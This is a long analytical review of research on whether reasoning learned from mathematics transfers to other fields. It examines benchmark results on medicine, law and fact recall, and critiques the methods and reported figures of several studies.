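| MedQA | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| TabFact | 66.8% | 67.8% | 66.4% | 65.8% |
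| LegalBench | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| FinBench | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

Hu and colleagues report that knowledge-heavy training produced a statistically significant gain in mathematics, but mathematics training lowered the average score on knowledge-heavy tests. They suggest that unstructured reasoning includes all of structured reasoning, so practising it also exercises the skills that mathematics needs.

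That conclusion is stronger than these numbers support. Knowledge-heavy training added one point each on GSM8K and MATH-500, half a point on another mathematics test, and 4.4 points on AIME, which has 30 problems. Mathematics training left law scores unchanged, slightly raised scores on PubMedQA and TabFact, and lowered them in finance and on MedQA. Every version of the model scored close to chance on MedQA, which has four options per question. Knowledge-heavy training lowered the finance and MedQA scores more than mathematics training did.

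Surprisingly, training on knowledge-heavy questions made the model worse at knowledge-heavy tests. The way the team built this run may explain why. They removed questions that only asked for a fact, and rewarded answers that matched the reference text. Average reward rose by 71% during training, so the model did learn something, but that may have included how the reference answers were worded. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) shows that such gains can extend to new questions from the same source. It calculates a minimum accuracy that holds with high probability on unseen questions, and this minimum was above the starting model's accuracy in all four fields tested, including general knowledge. But the tests in *Breaking Barriers* come from different collections than the training questions, and "knowledge-heavy"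 covers subjects as different as contracts and clinical trials.

The evidence for the asymmetry is no firmer among the published models. Models trained on general material gained 21.4 points in mathematics by the paper's count. The most striking case is Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, listed as trained on instruction following, whose AIME score rose from 2.9% to 56.2%. Practice in following instructions is unlikely to produce that gain, and the comparison is with Meta's original model, so it includes the effects of everything NVIDIA did to it. A finance model in the same study, Fin-o1-14B, fell from 67.5% to 22.1% on AIME. Any real gain also has a simpler explanation, since the results of *When Domains Interact* suggest that almost any reasoning practice brings out mathematics a model already knows.

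The experiment's main limitation is its starting model, which DeepSeek distilled from R1. That model had already learned to write long traces in which it checks its work and changes approach. The three runs therefore test whether more reinforcement learning helps a model that already has these habits. They don't test what happens when a model first acquires them, which is where Ren and colleagues found large gains in science. Five of the 14 published models in the first version of the study also began from this 1.5-billion-parameter model.

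### Another algorithm, another model and longer training

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The average outside mathematics fell by 2.4% relative to the starting scores, compared with 3.2% under GRPO, so the choice between these two algorithms evidently matters little.

By contrast, a run from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had not been distilled from R1, improved on all four mathematics tests and gained an average of 1.41 points outside mathematics. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems cannot have taught it that much medicine, so either its first score was artificially low or it already had medical knowledge that it was failing to use. Its MBPP score fell by 17 points, so the small average gain hides large changes in both directions.

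The best evidence that training on mathematics can lower scores in other fields comes from one run tested over time. After 100 steps, the model had gained 1.74 points in mathematics and lost 0.31 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47. Scores outside mathematics declined slowly but steadily and were below the starting level at every checkpoint. In the imitation run of Ren and colleagues, by contrast, scores in other fields recovered as training went on.

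Even so, effects of one or two points are hard to trust here. The paper lists two models that each made one pass through the mathematics problems. One scored 87.1% on MATH-500 and 23.3% on MedQA, while the other scored 72.6% and 30.8%. Whether they come from the training or the scoring, these gaps between nominally identical training runs are larger than most of the transfer effects the study was designed to measure.

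### Does training on several fields at once do better?

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that varied training favours strategies that work across environments. If so, training on a mixture of fields should transfer better than training on mathematics alone. Hu and colleagues tried a mixture of 13,333 problems from each of their three fields. It raised code scores by 1.9 points but lowered scores on knowledge-heavy tests by 2.2 points and on mathematics by 3.6. They describe this as a lower bound because they did not optimise the mixture.

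Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues made a much more thorough attempt in *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025; EACL 2026). They assembled about 589,000 questions, some 196,000 of them in mathematics and the rest in science, law, economics, the humanities and other subjects. So that a program could check the answers, they used multiple-choice questions or limited open answers to ten words. They then trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on different mixtures of these questions. The first two columns below are plain averages of the published scores.

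| Training | Five tests outside mathematics | Two mathematics tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 44.2% | 44.8% |
| Mathematics only | 51.2% | 74.3% | 57.8% |
| Other fields only | 49.2% | 63.6% | 53.3% |
| Two parts other fields, one part mathematics | 52.8% | 71.3% | 58.1% |

The best mixture was about one-third mathematics. It beat mathematics alone by an average of 0.30 points over all seven tests and 1.61 points on the five outside mathematics. Akter and colleagues describe the 1.61 points as the gain in average reasoning accuracy. In another experiment, having the model answer multiple-choice questions with only the option's letter, instead of the letter and the text, raised accuracy by 1.20 points.

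Even so, the advantage outside mathematics is probably real. The team also trained Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, and it scored 1.88 points higher on the same five tests after training on the mixture than after training on mathematics alone.

More surprisingly, training on mathematics alone produced about four-fifths of the mixture's gain on the tests outside mathematics, and did better there than training on the other fields without mathematics. This is close to the reverse of the asymmetry in *Breaking Barriers*. The most likely reason is that Qwen2.5-7B started as a raw base model. An attempt earned a reward only if both its answer and its format were right, and reinforcement learning could teach the model to reason at length and present its answers properly. The distilled model could already do most of this.

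The scores also depend on the kind of mathematics used in training, so a single run is a poor guide to what mathematics training does in general. Training for 250 steps on NuminaMath, a large open collection, raised the MMLU-Pro score from 45.0% to 52.1%. But 250 steps on the MATH collection lowered it to 31.6%, and 250 steps on synthetic problems lowered it to 28.1%. The synthetic problems also lowered the GPQA-Diamond score to 18.7%, which is below chance.

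### General habits or practice in the tested fields?

The mixture's extra gains more likely come from practice on the tested subjects than from general habits strengthened by varied training. The training pool contained 99,842 questions from the training portion of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 192,930 synthetic multiple-choice questions. Compared with training on mathematics alone, the best mixture gave 20.6% more correct answers on law in MMLU-Pro and 13.3% more on business. Akter and colleagues did not test the effect of leaving a subject out of training. The case for general habits would be much stronger if they had excluded only law and still found this gain in law.

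Training on questions from a field does not guarantee better scores in it either. Training only on the MMLU questions lowered the MMLU score from 74.2% to 69.8%. The best mixture raised that score only to 74.9%, but it raised the score on MMLU-Pro, which demands more reasoning, by 12.8 points. The model seems to have become better at using what it knew while learning few new facts, but the two exams also differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

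Akter and colleagues found that the mixture-trained model's correct answers were 28% shorter overall than those of the mathematics-only model. On the tests outside mathematics, they averaged 385 tokens against 639. The mixture-trained model wrote 62% more on mathematics than elsewhere, while the mathematics-only model wrote only 14% more. The mathematics-only model seems to have kept writing long answers in fields that didn't need them. Nobody counted checks or changes of course in these traces, but the mixture-trained model was more accurate outside mathematics while writing less, so more checking is unlikely to explain its advantage.

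Training on a mixture of fields doesn't always improve results in every one. When the 4-billion-parameter model in *When Domains Interact* trained on science and then mathematics, its GPQA score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. The reverse order gave 40.8%. Mixing mathematics, science and logic gave 40.0% on science but slightly lowered the mathematics score. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports little interference between fields and some mutual benefit among those that rely heavily on reasoning. The starting model also matters. In *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), training on questions drawn at random from several fields raised Qwen3-1.7B from 27.7% to 65.2% on HumanEval, a programming test, but left Llama-3.2-3B at 57.0%.

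Clearer evidence for a general way of working comes from a much stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks, the model improved on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points. Some of these benchmarks used software set-ups that the model had never trained with, and one involved projects lasting several hours. The paper attributes the gains to "a way of finishing work", because the model already had most of the domain knowledge. The transfer was between kinds of technical work in which a model can run its code and see what happens, so it fits the structured side of the distinction and does not show whether such training would help in law or medicine.

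For those fields, *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) takes a more direct approach, combining reinforcement learning on checkable questions in agriculture, law and medicine with training on texts from the same fields. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter model can then outperform one ten times its size. The method is promising, but the texts supply facts while the questions supply practice in reasoning, so we cannot tell from a higher exam score whether the model had been missing the facts or the practice. Finding out requires tests that score knowledge and reasoning separately, which researchers have built for medicine.

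## Medical questions with knowledge and reasoning scored separately

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) tries to separate missing medical knowledge from faulty reasoning by scoring each step of a reasoning trace twice, once for whether its medical claim is true and once for how far it moves towards the right answer. The paper concludes that medical questions depend mainly on knowledge, which other medical studies support. It also concludes that reasoning ability from mathematics and code does not transfer well to medical questions, but it bases this on a comparison of two models that differ in knowledge as well as reasoning.

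### How the two scores work

For both scores, GPT-4o first divides a trace into steps. To calculate the Knowledge Index, it turns the medical claim in each step into a question, looks up the answer in a collection of medical textbooks, and judges whether the step agrees with it. For a trace of *t* steps,

Knowledge Index = (1/t) × Σ consistentᵢ

where consistentᵢ is 1 if step *i* agrees with the textbooks and 0 if it does not. A trace in which five of six steps agree scores 83%.

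Information Gain uses another model, Qwen2.5-7B without any medical training, as a measuring instrument. It receives the question and the first *i* steps of the trace, and the researchers read off the probability it assigns to the correct answer. They convert this probability, Pᵢ, into perplexity, a measure of uncertainty. The usual conversion for an answer of *N* tokens is

PPLᵢ = Pᵢ^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 1 means certainty. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

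Information Gain = (1/t) × Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ)

Suppose perplexity starts at 4.0 and falls to 3.0, 1.8 and 1.6 over the three steps of a trace. The Information Gain is the average of the three drops (1.0, 1.2 and 0.2), which is 0.8.

The intermediate values in this sum cancel, which leaves (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / t. The score therefore depends only on the starting perplexity, the final perplexity and the number of steps. If the model in the example adds a fourth step to check its answer, and perplexity stays at 1.6, its score falls to 0.6 although the check did no harm. A wrong turn followed by a successful backtrack lowers the score in the same way. The paper reports that supervised fine-tuning reduced Information Gain by 38.9% on average, and interprets this as a loss of reasoning quality. But it also reports that fine-tuned models wrote more redundant steps, which would lower the score even if they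 reasoned just as well.

A different weakness of the Knowledge Index is that it penalises false statements but not omissions, so a trace can score 100% without containing the fact that determines the answer.

### True statements and the less suitable drug

One of the paper's examples shows this weakness. Asked which eye drop to give for a certain disease, the model chose fluorometholone, a steroid. Every medical claim in its trace was correct, and the researchers call its reasoning sound, but the model had not considered safer alternatives. The expected answer was ketotifen, an antihistamine with fewer side effects.

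The researchers present the example as a nuanced decision of the kind that medicine requires and mathematics does not, but it is less clear what the model was missing. It may have lacked the facts about the drugs' side effects, in which case no amount of checking would have helped. Or it may have had the facts but not compared the drugs, in which case a habit of considering alternatives could have led it to the right answer. Asking the model directly which drug has fewer side effects would help distinguish these explanations.

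### The general model and the distilled model

The main experiment gave the same medical training to two 7-billion-parameter models, the general base model Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek's R1. The team fine-tuned both on about 40,000 clinical questions with worked reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on the same questions, rewarding answers that a separate medical model judged correct. The table gives averages over five medical tests.

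| Starting model | Medical training | Accuracy | Knowledge Index | Information Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fine-tuning | 52.79% | 63.40% | 2.347 |
| General | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.02% | 64.23% | 2.348 |
| R1-distilled | Fine-tuning | 38.07% | 56.49% | 2.249 |
| R1-distilled | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 31.48% | 54.29% | 2.309 |

The model with more practice at mathematical reasoning did much worse, and reinforcement learning widened the gap from about 15 points to 29.

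The paper's text gives the average score as 54.06%, but its table gives 60.02%. The table is probably right. Its five test scores average 60.02%, and *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores averaging 59.2% on the same five tests for HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a published model whose developers used the same medical data.

The discrepancy affects the paper's reported correlation of 0.998 between the Knowledge Index and accuracy. Calculating the correlation from the four rows above gives 0.987. Replacing 60.02% with 54.06% gives 0.998, so the published correlation apparently uses the number in the text.

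Both values come from four versions of two models, so they are less impressive than they would be with many models. The general model beat the distilled one on both measures, which alone is enough to produce a high correlation. That correlation does not show that the false statements caused the wrong answers.

The two scores also don't explain the largest improvement in the table. Reinforcement learning raised the general model's accuracy by 7.2 points, but its Knowledge Index rose by only 0.8 points and its Information Gain by 0.001. The improvement came from something neither score measures well, such as choosing the right option at the end of a trace.

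### The distilled model started from a mathematics model

DeepSeek built the distilled model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics that its developer, Qwen (2024), does not recommend for other tasks. DeepSeek then fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of which were mathematics or code. The researchers nevertheless call the distilled model a variant of Qwen2.5-7B in their appendix, and describe the comparison as fair because the two models share a backbone.

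The distilled model therefore had different reasoning habits from the general one, but it probably also had less medical knowledge before either received any medical training. That difference would be expected to give it a lower Knowledge Index. The researchers suggest that the new medical knowledge conflicted with what the model had learned from R1's texts. This is possible, but their experiment cannot distinguish such a conflict from the effect of knowing less medicine at the start.

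A suitable control would be Qwen2.5-Math-7B given the same medical training without being distilled first. If it also scored about 38%, the starting model would explain most of the gap. If it scored about 50%, distillation would be the likely cause. The team used Qwen2.5-Math-7B in its mathematics experiments but does not report this comparison.

The same problem affects the three controlled runs of Hu and colleagues. The runs started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same distilled series, which DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This may be why the model's MedQA scores stayed near chance.

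Distillation also differs from reinforcement learning, so the distilled model's poor results are weak evidence of how reinforcement learning on mathematics would affect a general model. The results also conflict with those of Ren and colleagues, who found that imitating full mathematical traces raised science scores when training went on long enough, though their model started from a general base.

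### Removing false facts without adding new ones

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* makes a more persuasive observation about reinforcement learning on medical questions themselves. Starting from the general base model, it raised the Knowledge Index from 49.71% to 60.24% without any prior fine-tuning, while fine-tuning alone raised it to 63.40%. (Elsewhere the paper puts the gain from reinforcement learning at 12.4 points instead of 10.5, and its gain after fine-tuning at 2.2 points instead of the table's 0.8.)

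Surprisingly, a larger share of the model's claims were true after training, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to avoid lines of reasoning that contained false claims. Suppose a model makes ten claims, six of them true. If it stops making three of the false ones, its Knowledge Index rises from 60% to 86%, although it has learned no new facts.

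One example is a question about a patient who lost hearing after chemotherapy. The answer depended on how the responsible drug works. Cisplatin and carboplatin can both damage hearing, and both work by cross-linking DNA. The fine-tuned model chose carboplatin and wrongly attributed its effect to free radicals. After reinforcement learning, the model chose cisplatin and avoided the error.

This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' account, in which training changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has, but one example cannot show that pruning is the main cause. A correct answer also provides information, so rewarding a model for the right drug thousands of times could strengthen an association it barely had. The effect was not universal, since the distilled model's Knowledge Index fell by 2.2 points when the team added reinforcement learning.

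### Making a model keep thinking

Huang and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps, using a design that avoids the problem with the starting model. They began with general Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions. From about 196,000 medical questions, they kept those that neither the 7-billion nor the 32-billion-parameter version could answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a reasoning trace for each of these questions, and they kept the traces that ended in a correct answer. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of these examples, and the smaller model also on the full set of about 23,000.

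| Model | Average over ten medical tests |
|---|---|
| 7B, told to think step by step | 53.41% |
| 7B, after 1,000 medical traces | 57.76% |
| 7B, after 23,000 medical traces | 60.32% |
| 32B, told to think step by step | 60.99% |
| 32B, after 1,000 medical traces | 68.24% |

A thousand questions can cover only a small part of medicine, so most of the first 4.35-point gain probably came from making better use of knowledge the model already had. The gain was also nearly as large on the seven tests from unfamiliar sources (4.3 points) as on the three from collections that had supplied training questions (4.5 points). The larger model, which presumably knew more medicine, gained 7.25 points from the same examples. This is reasonable evidence that a way of reasoning can help a model answer medical questions when it has the necessary knowledge, although these traces taught reasoning about medicine,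 not mathematics.

The team then varied how long the models could think by setting a budget, a cap on the number of tokens a model may write before answering. Accuracy generally rose with the budget and levelled off at around 4,000 tokens, after which it sometimes fell. One likely reason for the levelling-off is that the models had little more to write, since most of their training traces were about 1,000 tokens long and few exceeded 3,000.

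In forced thinking, a program replaces the marker that ends a model's reasoning with the word "Wait", so the model has to continue. Researchers had found that this often made models check and correct their answers in mathematics, but repeating it several times made hardly any difference on the medical tests.

In one failure, the model had to identify the structure that stops kidneys fused at their lower ends from rising to their normal position during development. It first gave the correct answer, the inferior mesenteric artery, but when the program forced it to continue, it produced some incorrect anatomy and changed to a wrong answer. In another case, the 7-billion-parameter model with 1,000 training examples reasoned at greater length than the others but lacked the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. The two models that had this fact answered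 correctly after much less reasoning.

A flat accuracy curve can hide changes in both directions. If a model is right on a share *a* of questions, and forced thinking repairs a share *w* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *r* of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = w × (1 − a) − r × a

If a model with 70% accuracy rechecks its answers, correcting 10% of the wrong ones and spoiling 5% of the right ones, its accuracy falls by half a percentage point. Rechecking therefore helps a model that is usually right only if it corrects a much larger share of wrong answers than it spoils of right ones. Repeating a calculation in mathematics can reveal a mistake, but trying again to remember which artery is involved may only produce a different answer, with no sign of which is correct.

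Some reasoning is still better than none. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, tested Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models of many sizes on 15 sets of 200 medical questions. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 15 to 20% for smaller models and 5 to 10% for larger ones. Most of the improvement came within the first 256 tokens, and returns diminished after 512. For the DeepSeek models, however, the team made short reasoning traces by cutting off long ones, so longer traces may have scored better partly because they were complete.

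### Finding errors that are not there

A model that checks medical claims can fail by accepting false ones or by rejecting true ones. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of failure with 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them correct and half containing a single error. The models had to decide whether each text contained an error and, if so, where.

The table shows DeepSeek-R1's results on the first task. In the debate condition, several copies of the model argued until they agreed. MDAgents, a medical framework, uses more agents for harder cases. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming the model reached a verdict on every text.

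| Method | Wrong texts flagged | Correct texts flagged | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 91% | 75% | 58% |
| With debate | 96% | 84% | 56% |
| With MDAgents | 98% | 83% | 57% |
| With three retrieved reference texts | 87% | 49% | 69% |

On its own, DeepSeek-R1 flagged three-quarters of the correct texts as wrong, and it scored only slightly above the 50% it would have got by calling every text wrong. More deliberation caught a few more real errors but raised many more false alarms. He and colleagues call this over-criticism, and found it in all five models they tested with debate and MDAgents. They suggest, but did not test, that this happens because an agent visibly contributes to a discussion when it proposes an error but adds little when it agrees that a text is correct.

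The small vision-language models in Jin and colleagues' work had the opposite bias. Checking can evidently be too lenient in one setting and too strict in another, so the number of checks in a trace is a poor guide to how useful they are.

Reference texts helped far more than debate did, but they had the advantage of coming from the same sources as the test material. With medical journals and guidelines instead, the models improved much less at locating errors. The scores are lower than they would be on ordinary texts because the team removed every text that all seven models in a preliminary group, including DeepSeek-R1, had judged correctly.

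*MedFact* also compares general and medical reasoning, with better controls than the comparison in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*. Two teams had each fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples. One used a general-purpose set to produce s1.1, whose training method was known for its results on difficult mathematics. The other used Huang and colleagues' medical set. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall in locating errors.

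| Model | Normal reasoning | With forced thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.444 | not reported |
| After 1,000 general examples | 0.311 | 0.332 |
| After 1,000 medical examples | 0.508 | 0.493 |

General reasoning practice made the model considerably worse at locating medical errors, while medical practice made it better. He and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of medical knowledge, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the starting model had no special medical training either and did better. The general examples may have taught the model to look for the wrong kinds of error, or to present its findings in a way that GPT-4o, the judge, was less likely to accept. Forced thinking changed the scores by about two points or less, and in opposite directions.

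Medical experts who examined DeepSeek-R1's mistakes attributed 76% of them to insufficient medical knowledge. This category included outdated information and confusion between related conditions, but also cases in which the model's explanation contradicted its own verdict. Such contradictions are failures of reasoning, so missing facts alone probably caused fewer than 76% of the mistakes.

### Stronger models on difficult diagnoses

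The models in these experiments are small or more than a year old, and current systems do much better. Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* on October 22, 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

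The system starts with a short description of the patient. Several agents with different roles propose diagnoses, challenge each other, ask questions and order tests, then revise their conclusions as results arrive. This process resembles the habits researchers have studied in mathematics, particularly checking a hypothesis and abandoning it when it fails. But the comparison with physicians cannot show how much these habits contributed, because the system and the physicians also differed in how much medicine they knew. Access to facts clearly mattered for the physicians, since those without reference materials reached only 22%, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). If the two groups of physicians were otherwise similar, looking things up raised their score by about 14 points.

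Running the same model with and without the agents is more informative, because its stored knowledge stays the same. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* gives these results for the hard cases:

| Underlying model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

An organised procedure therefore helped all three models, and the weakest gained the most. But on the emergency cases it made almost no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. Some of the reference diagnoses for those cases may be wrong, which would limit any system's score. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the diagnosis in 13.

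Even the gains on the hard cases do not show that the reasoning was better. A system that asks different questions and orders different tests gets different information about the patient, so it may reach the right diagnosis because it has better evidence. The results also do not show where the underlying models learned their reasoning habits, because their developers trained them on much more than mathematics. To separate knowledge from reasoning, researchers would have to give every model the same complete case file and test separately whether it knew the medical facts needed for the diagnosis.

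## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

The medical studies often left it unclear whether a model lacked a fact or had stored it but failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possibilities for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest of the 13 models tested had stored nearly all of the facts, but could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation and from recalling related facts. Neither study measured checking or backtracking, or showed that training on mathematics produced the effect.

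### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. An ordinary test would count the second answer as wrong, even though the model has stored the connection.

To test whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer, and ask it to continue. In another version, they add a direct question after the same text. The model probably saw this text or something like it in training, so the fact should be easiest to reproduce here. A model that passes either version has encoded the fact.

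To test whether a model knows a fact, they take the article away and ask four questions. They ask twice for the club given the band, in different wordings, and twice for the band given the club. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four correctly. The remaining four of the ten questions per fact are multiple-choice versions of these.

The model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the answers:

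grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A grade above 0.5 is a pass. The encoding tests never allow thinking, because a model might then work out an answer it had not stored. The researchers ran the other questions both with and without thinking, for a total of more than four million graded answers. They used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | In the Oasis example |
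|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | The model answers all four questions at once |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | It needs to reason before it can answer all four |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | It can complete the article but fails at least one question, even with thinking |
| Encoding failure | No | No | It can neither complete the article nor answer all four |
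| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | It works out the club from the band's Manchester origins and the club's reputation for new bands |

### How much the models store and recall

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
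| Gemma 3, 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 had encoded but failed to recall 34% of all the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%, though the paper's introduction gives the range as 25 to 33%. With thinking, these figures fell to 12% and 11%. Among the Gemma models, greater size mainly improved storage. As size increased, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, partly because the larger models had stored more facts that they could then fail to recall.

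The size of the gap depends on the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one question out of two, and as known only if it passes four out of four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two 99% of the time but all four only 66% of the time. It would seem to have a large recall problem even though the questions were equally hard. Results on the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is smaller. A gap also remains when only two passes out of two are required. GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's own direction for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%.

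A strong model probably also guesses some answers from the article text, even though Calderon and colleagues tried to select answers that nobody could guess that way.

The pattern of failures is better evidence of a recall problem than the headline numbers. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the popular group but only 63.3% in the obscure one. Reversed questions were harder for 12 of the 13 models when they had to produce the answer. When the models could choose from four options, the reversed questions were no harder and nine models did better on them, so a model can evidently recognise a connection that it cannot produce.

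### What thinking recovers

In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but did not directly know. The paper reports a recovery rate for unencoded facts of 5 to 15% in a figure caption and 5 to 20% in the main text. The wider range is correct, because the published profile shares imply about 4 to 19%. The percentages for the best models are based on very few facts: for Gemini 3 Pro, thinking recovered roughly six of about 40 unencoded facts.

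Calderon and colleagues say that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on obscure facts and 11.3 on popular ones, but the obscure facts also left more room for improvement. Thinking recovered about 55% of the obscure facts that the model had failed to recall directly, compared with about 73% of the popular ones.

In GPT-5 and most of the Gemini models, thinking also increased the share of questions that the model answered correctly nearly every time. More varied answers would not explain this, because they would make a model right by luck occasionally but not consistently. They could explain the results for the Gemma models, which had no special training in thinking and only received a prompt to reason step by step. All but the smallest of these became more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts and less likely to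 be right consistently.

### The same model with reasoning switched on and off

Gekhman and colleagues tested models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so each model's stored knowledge was the same in both modes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B answered each of 2,000 questions 100 times per mode. Half the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and half from EntityQuestions, whose questions are built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

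Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, and the advantage often grew with more attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse at high k in mathematics, but they compared models before and after training, not the same model with and without reasoning. Single-answer accuracy, which lucky guesses inflate less, also rose.

Breaking questions into parts cannot explain why reasoning helps with questions that need only one step, which make up about 90% of SimpleQA-Verified. If reasoning worked this way, it should help most with questions that have parts. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning benefited more than simple ones, though there were too few of these complex questions to rule out a moderate difference.

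### Extra computation

To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the team replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer the question.

| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

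The last row comes from another part of the paper and leaves out 25 questions from the first test and 39 from the second, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, meaningless text seems to have produced most of the improvement in single-answer accuracy.

Filler text after the question can help because a language model passes every token through all its layers and, when it writes an answer, can draw on the results at every earlier position. The filler therefore gives the model more computation to use, even though the words add no information. The gain could also come from reasoning mode itself, if training made the model better at answering with reasoning switched on. To check this, the team tried a single "Let me think." in the same mode. The long filler consistently did better, so length matters, although some of the 5.6-point gain on SimpleQA-Verified may still come from the mode.

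On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew as the filler lengthened to 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

In one example, the model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. With reasoning off, it answered 2019. With reasoning on, it restated the question, planned a web search that it could not carry out, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

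Early studies found no benefit from filler, and its effect still varies between models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 filler items raised the accuracy of Kimi, an open model, from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task called 2-fact addition. DeepSeek's model improved only from 21.1% to 24.1%, and a large Qwen model did not improve. Filler placed before the question didn't help on any of the tasks, which would fit with models using the extra positions to work on a question they have already read.

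### Recalling related facts

Filler never matched full reasoning on pass@k, so Gekhman and colleagues also examined what the reasoning traces contained. They found few chains of deduction. The traces mostly contained candidate answers, recalled facts about the topic or descriptions of a search.

Gekhman and colleagues had another model extract the facts from each reasoning trace and remove those that only repeated the question or that linked either the correct answer or the model's own answer to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered with reasoning off and the remaining facts in its prompt. This recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning and did considerably better than filler of similar length. When they inserted the list as the model's reasoning instead, this matched full reasoning on EntityQuestions with far fewer tokens. They call the effect factual priming, by analogy with human memory,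 in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

A list could still mention the answer without identifying it as the answer, which would make the task easier. The researchers also tested lists with every fact that mentioned the answer removed. The gain shrank, but the remaining facts still helped more than the filler.

These experiments do not fully separate the benefit of extra computation from the benefit of facts. Facts take up tokens too, so they also add computation, and the filler results are strongest for single answers while the fact results concern many attempts.

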